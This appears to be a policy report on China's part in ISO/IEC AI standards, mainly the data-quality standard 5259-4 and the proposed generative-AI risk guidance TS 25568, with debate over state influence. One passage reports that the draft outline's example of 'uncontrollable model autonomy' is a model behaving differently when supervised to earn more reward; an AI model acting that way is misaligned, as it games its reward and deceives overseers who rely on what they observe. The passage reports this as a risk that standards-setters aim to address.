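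ISO and IEC published the standard on 15 July 2024. The public catalogue entries do not record which country proposed it, or any votes or objections. But it needed broad support to become a full International Standard, and China had only one vote.

China has no vote in the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, but CEN later also approved the text. It did so without changes in May 2025, according to iTeh Standards, and national bodies in 34 European countries had until November 2025 to make it a national standard.

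Fan Kefeng, deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, told the November press conference that European bodies had adopted 5259-4 as an important technical reference for assessing whether AI complies with the rules. That is only loosely true, because the European Commission has not cited the standard in the Official Journal, so following it does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. JTC 21 is writing a separate standard on data sets to provide that presumption.

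### ISO/IEC TS 25568, on the risks of generative AI

A procedure for checking labels seems unlikely to favour one country's companies or political system, but guidance on what generative AI should and should not produce is more sensitive. The Standardization Administration of China (SAC), the country's national body, proposed such guidance in 2024. Its proposal form, *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), names An Qing of the technology company Alibaba as project leader.

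SAC argued that the existing standards had gaps. ISO/IEC 23894, on risk management, does not cover sources of risk specific to generative AI, and ISO/IEC 42001 has no controls designed for them. No ISO standard set out which organisation should deal with which risk when one company develops a model, another adapts it and a third sells the product.

ISO/IEC opened the ballot on the proposal on 30 October 2024, and DIN dates the start of the project to 12 February 2025. According to ISO/IEC, comments on the committee draft opened on 8 May 2026, more than eight months later than SAC had planned. That is the latest known step, and SAC's January 2027 publication target now looks hard to meet.

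The votes are not public. BSI invited comments on the proposal in Britain but does not display any objections. The proposal became a project, so some other countries must have wanted the document enough to supply experts.

At the November press conference, Chinese officials called TS 25568 the first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2026). Whether it was first depends on what counts as governing. In the month the ballot opened, SC 42 also agreed to vote on another project, about the quality of generative AI output, and Singapore later made a similar claim to be first, for testing. TS 25568 is also a technical specification containing guidance, so it has less standing than a full international standard.

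### What the early outline contained

The officials presented TS 25568 as a response to deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models, but ISO's outline draft from June 2024 covered much more. Its eight objectives included preventing catastrophic threats, including easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and avoiding "uncontrollable model autonomy". The draft's example of such autonomy was a model that learns to behave differently when people are supervising it, in order to earn a higher reward.

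These are close to the two dangerous capabilities that ministers described a month earlier at the AI Seoul Summit, in a statement that does not list China as a supporter. China also brought them to SC 42 two years before ANSI invited Americans to help write a standard on frontier AI risk. The two sides seem to share many concerns about the most severe risks.

Two other passages show how such a text could favour particular rules or companies. The objective on accuracy required generated content to "align with mainstream social values and objective laws". China already requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A government could cite an international document with this wording when it orders a chatbot to avoid political criticism. But under the objective on fairness, content was supposed to reflect "various preferences in society", which could support allowing such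 criticism.

In the second passage, the drafters assigned responsibility for malicious use to AI providers and regulators and did not list the developer of the underlying model. They considered it unreasonable to hold any single party accountable for malicious users, because a model's developer has difficulty managing them. If a criminal used a chatbot to write malware, for example, the company that offers the chatbot would have to deal with the risk, but the company that trained the model might not.

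Alibaba could benefit from this wording because it develops models, but it also offers AI services to customers, which would make it a provider. American model developers would gain from the same wording, so it looks more like an industry interest than a Chinese one. The wording also conflicts with the promises that developers made in Seoul to assess their own models and limit severe risks. The committee draft is not public, so it is unclear whether it still contains either passage.

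### The fear of state direction

Critics worry more about the Chinese state's involvement than about individual passages. The Diplomat's *Is China Stacking the Technology Deck by Setting International Standards?* (2021) describes a state-directed strategy to gain a structural advantage, partly by winning influence in standards bodies. War on the Rocks' *The Measure of a Country* warned of a coming plan, China Standards 2035, to expand China's political power through standards.

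According to Sheehan and Feldgoise, China Standards 2035 was a research project whose recommendations caused fighting within the bureaucracy, and the government did not adopt all of them. The state still directs much of China's standards work. Wang reports that the regulator organises leading companies and research institutes to run international projects. A government guide to AI standards, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats their internationalisation as part of developing China's AI industry.

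Other governments are also involved in standards work. A Singaporean government agency did preparatory work for TS 42119-8, and the American initiative on standards for AI agents aims at "cementing U.S. dominance". Chinese state involvement is a problem only if Chinese participants break the rules or get results that their technical arguments do not justify.

Sheehan and Feldgoise found some evidence of attempts at undue influence. In 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese participants at two telecommunications meetings had been told to vote for a proposal from Huawei. To see how common this was, Sheehan and Feldgoise read what 15 American private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations, had told NIST. One described a case of undue influence, and two more said the concern existed. American standards professionals told Sheehan and Feldgoise privately that such cases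 were exceptions.

They found that manipulation was rare and mostly unsuccessful, but called this conclusion tentative, because companies might keep quiet about it for fear of reprisals in China. Fifteen submissions are a small sample, and they date from 2021, before SC 42 had any projects on generative AI. Nobody seems to have repeated the exercise for AI standards.

Two practices worry Sheehan and Feldgoise more. The Chinese government pays companies for each proposal they submit. This has produced many weak proposals, especially at ITU, and has driven some American companies away from such bodies. The government also provides money and technical staff for writing strong proposals. This support is probably more important in SC 42, because whoever writes the early drafts often has an outsized influence on the final text. Providing it does not necessarily break any rule, and NIST hopes to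 gain the same advantage with its zero drafts.

### The case for one process

The usual reply to these fears is that each country has one vote. If 30 participating members vote on TS 25568, China needs 19 others to approve it, however many experts it has registered. The working group also has to reach consensus before that vote. Sheehan and Feldgoise consider ISO harder to manipulate than ITU, where governments are the members, partly because ISO has given up less of its procedure for speed. If governments get faster AI standards by cutting a round of comments, reviewers will have one fewer chance to catch a passage like the one on mainstream values.

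Sheehan and Feldgoise think the most important protection is that standards are voluntary, so companies can ignore a bad one. This protection is weaker for AI safety than for most technology, because lawmakers may refer to a standard in statutes and a government can make an international standard compulsory at home. They also warn that China can push its domestic standards through ITU and then require foreign companies to follow the "international" version.

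Research suggests that cooperation on AI standards depends as much on the subject as on the countries involved. *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting* (von Ingersleben-Seip, 2023) finds that American and Chinese experts readily work together on technical standards in transnational bodies, but that governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical standards in international organisations. It attributes the difference partly to who belongs to each organisation. ISO/IEC 5259-4 fits the pattern of technical cooperation well. TS 25568 is harder to classify, because experts are writing it but its subjects range from attacks on prompts to social values.

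Cooperation can also change practice inside China. By the end of 2025, China had converted 88.9 per cent of international standards into domestic ones, according to the regulator's figures in Cheng. In February 2023, Sheehan and Feldgoise thought a government target of 85 per cent alignment was unrealistic, though the two percentages may not measure the same thing. If most ISO texts become Chinese standards, a British or Japanese expert who improves a draft in SC 42 may also improve the rules that Chinese developers follow.

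Excluding China would end that influence, and China could promote its own standards abroad instead. The translations into 12 languages would make this easier. American and European standards experts told Sheehan and Feldgoise that exclusion would probably destroy the international system. Sheehan and Feldgoise recommend monitoring for abuse and helping more Americans take part.

For SC 42, the case for keeping China in the process is stronger, because the known examples of manipulation come from telecommunications and 5259-4, a Chinese-led text, won wide acceptance. But giving each country one vote protects the final decision better than the drafting. The working group for TS 25568 needs enough experts from other countries to challenge vague wording before it reaches a ballot.

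### Chinese counterparts of the institutes

China divides the work of an AI safety institute among several bodies. One is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which Fort suggested as a partner for the United States. In February 2025, it joined universities and research laboratories in the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to AI safety institutes abroad. The China Electronics Standardization Institute is more directly involved in standards, as Fan's role at the press conference suggests.

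The market regulator and China's main planning agency also issued guidelines in 2026 on building the capacity to measure AI, according to Huanqiu's *Two Departments Plan AI Measurement Capacity*. The guidelines call for ways to measure whether AI is reliable, safe and trustworthy, and for reference data sets that different testers can share. NIST and the Network do similar work. If their methods and China's are incompatible, a company might have to test the same model twice, and SC 42 would have to choose between the methods or accept both.

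Chinese testers can read the Network's published guidance even though China is not a member. A national body such as BSI could also appoint an institute's researcher to the group writing TS 25568, which needs the kind of evidence the institutes collect. The 2024 outline still had only headings for the clauses on the likelihood and severity of each harm and the controls that would reduce it.
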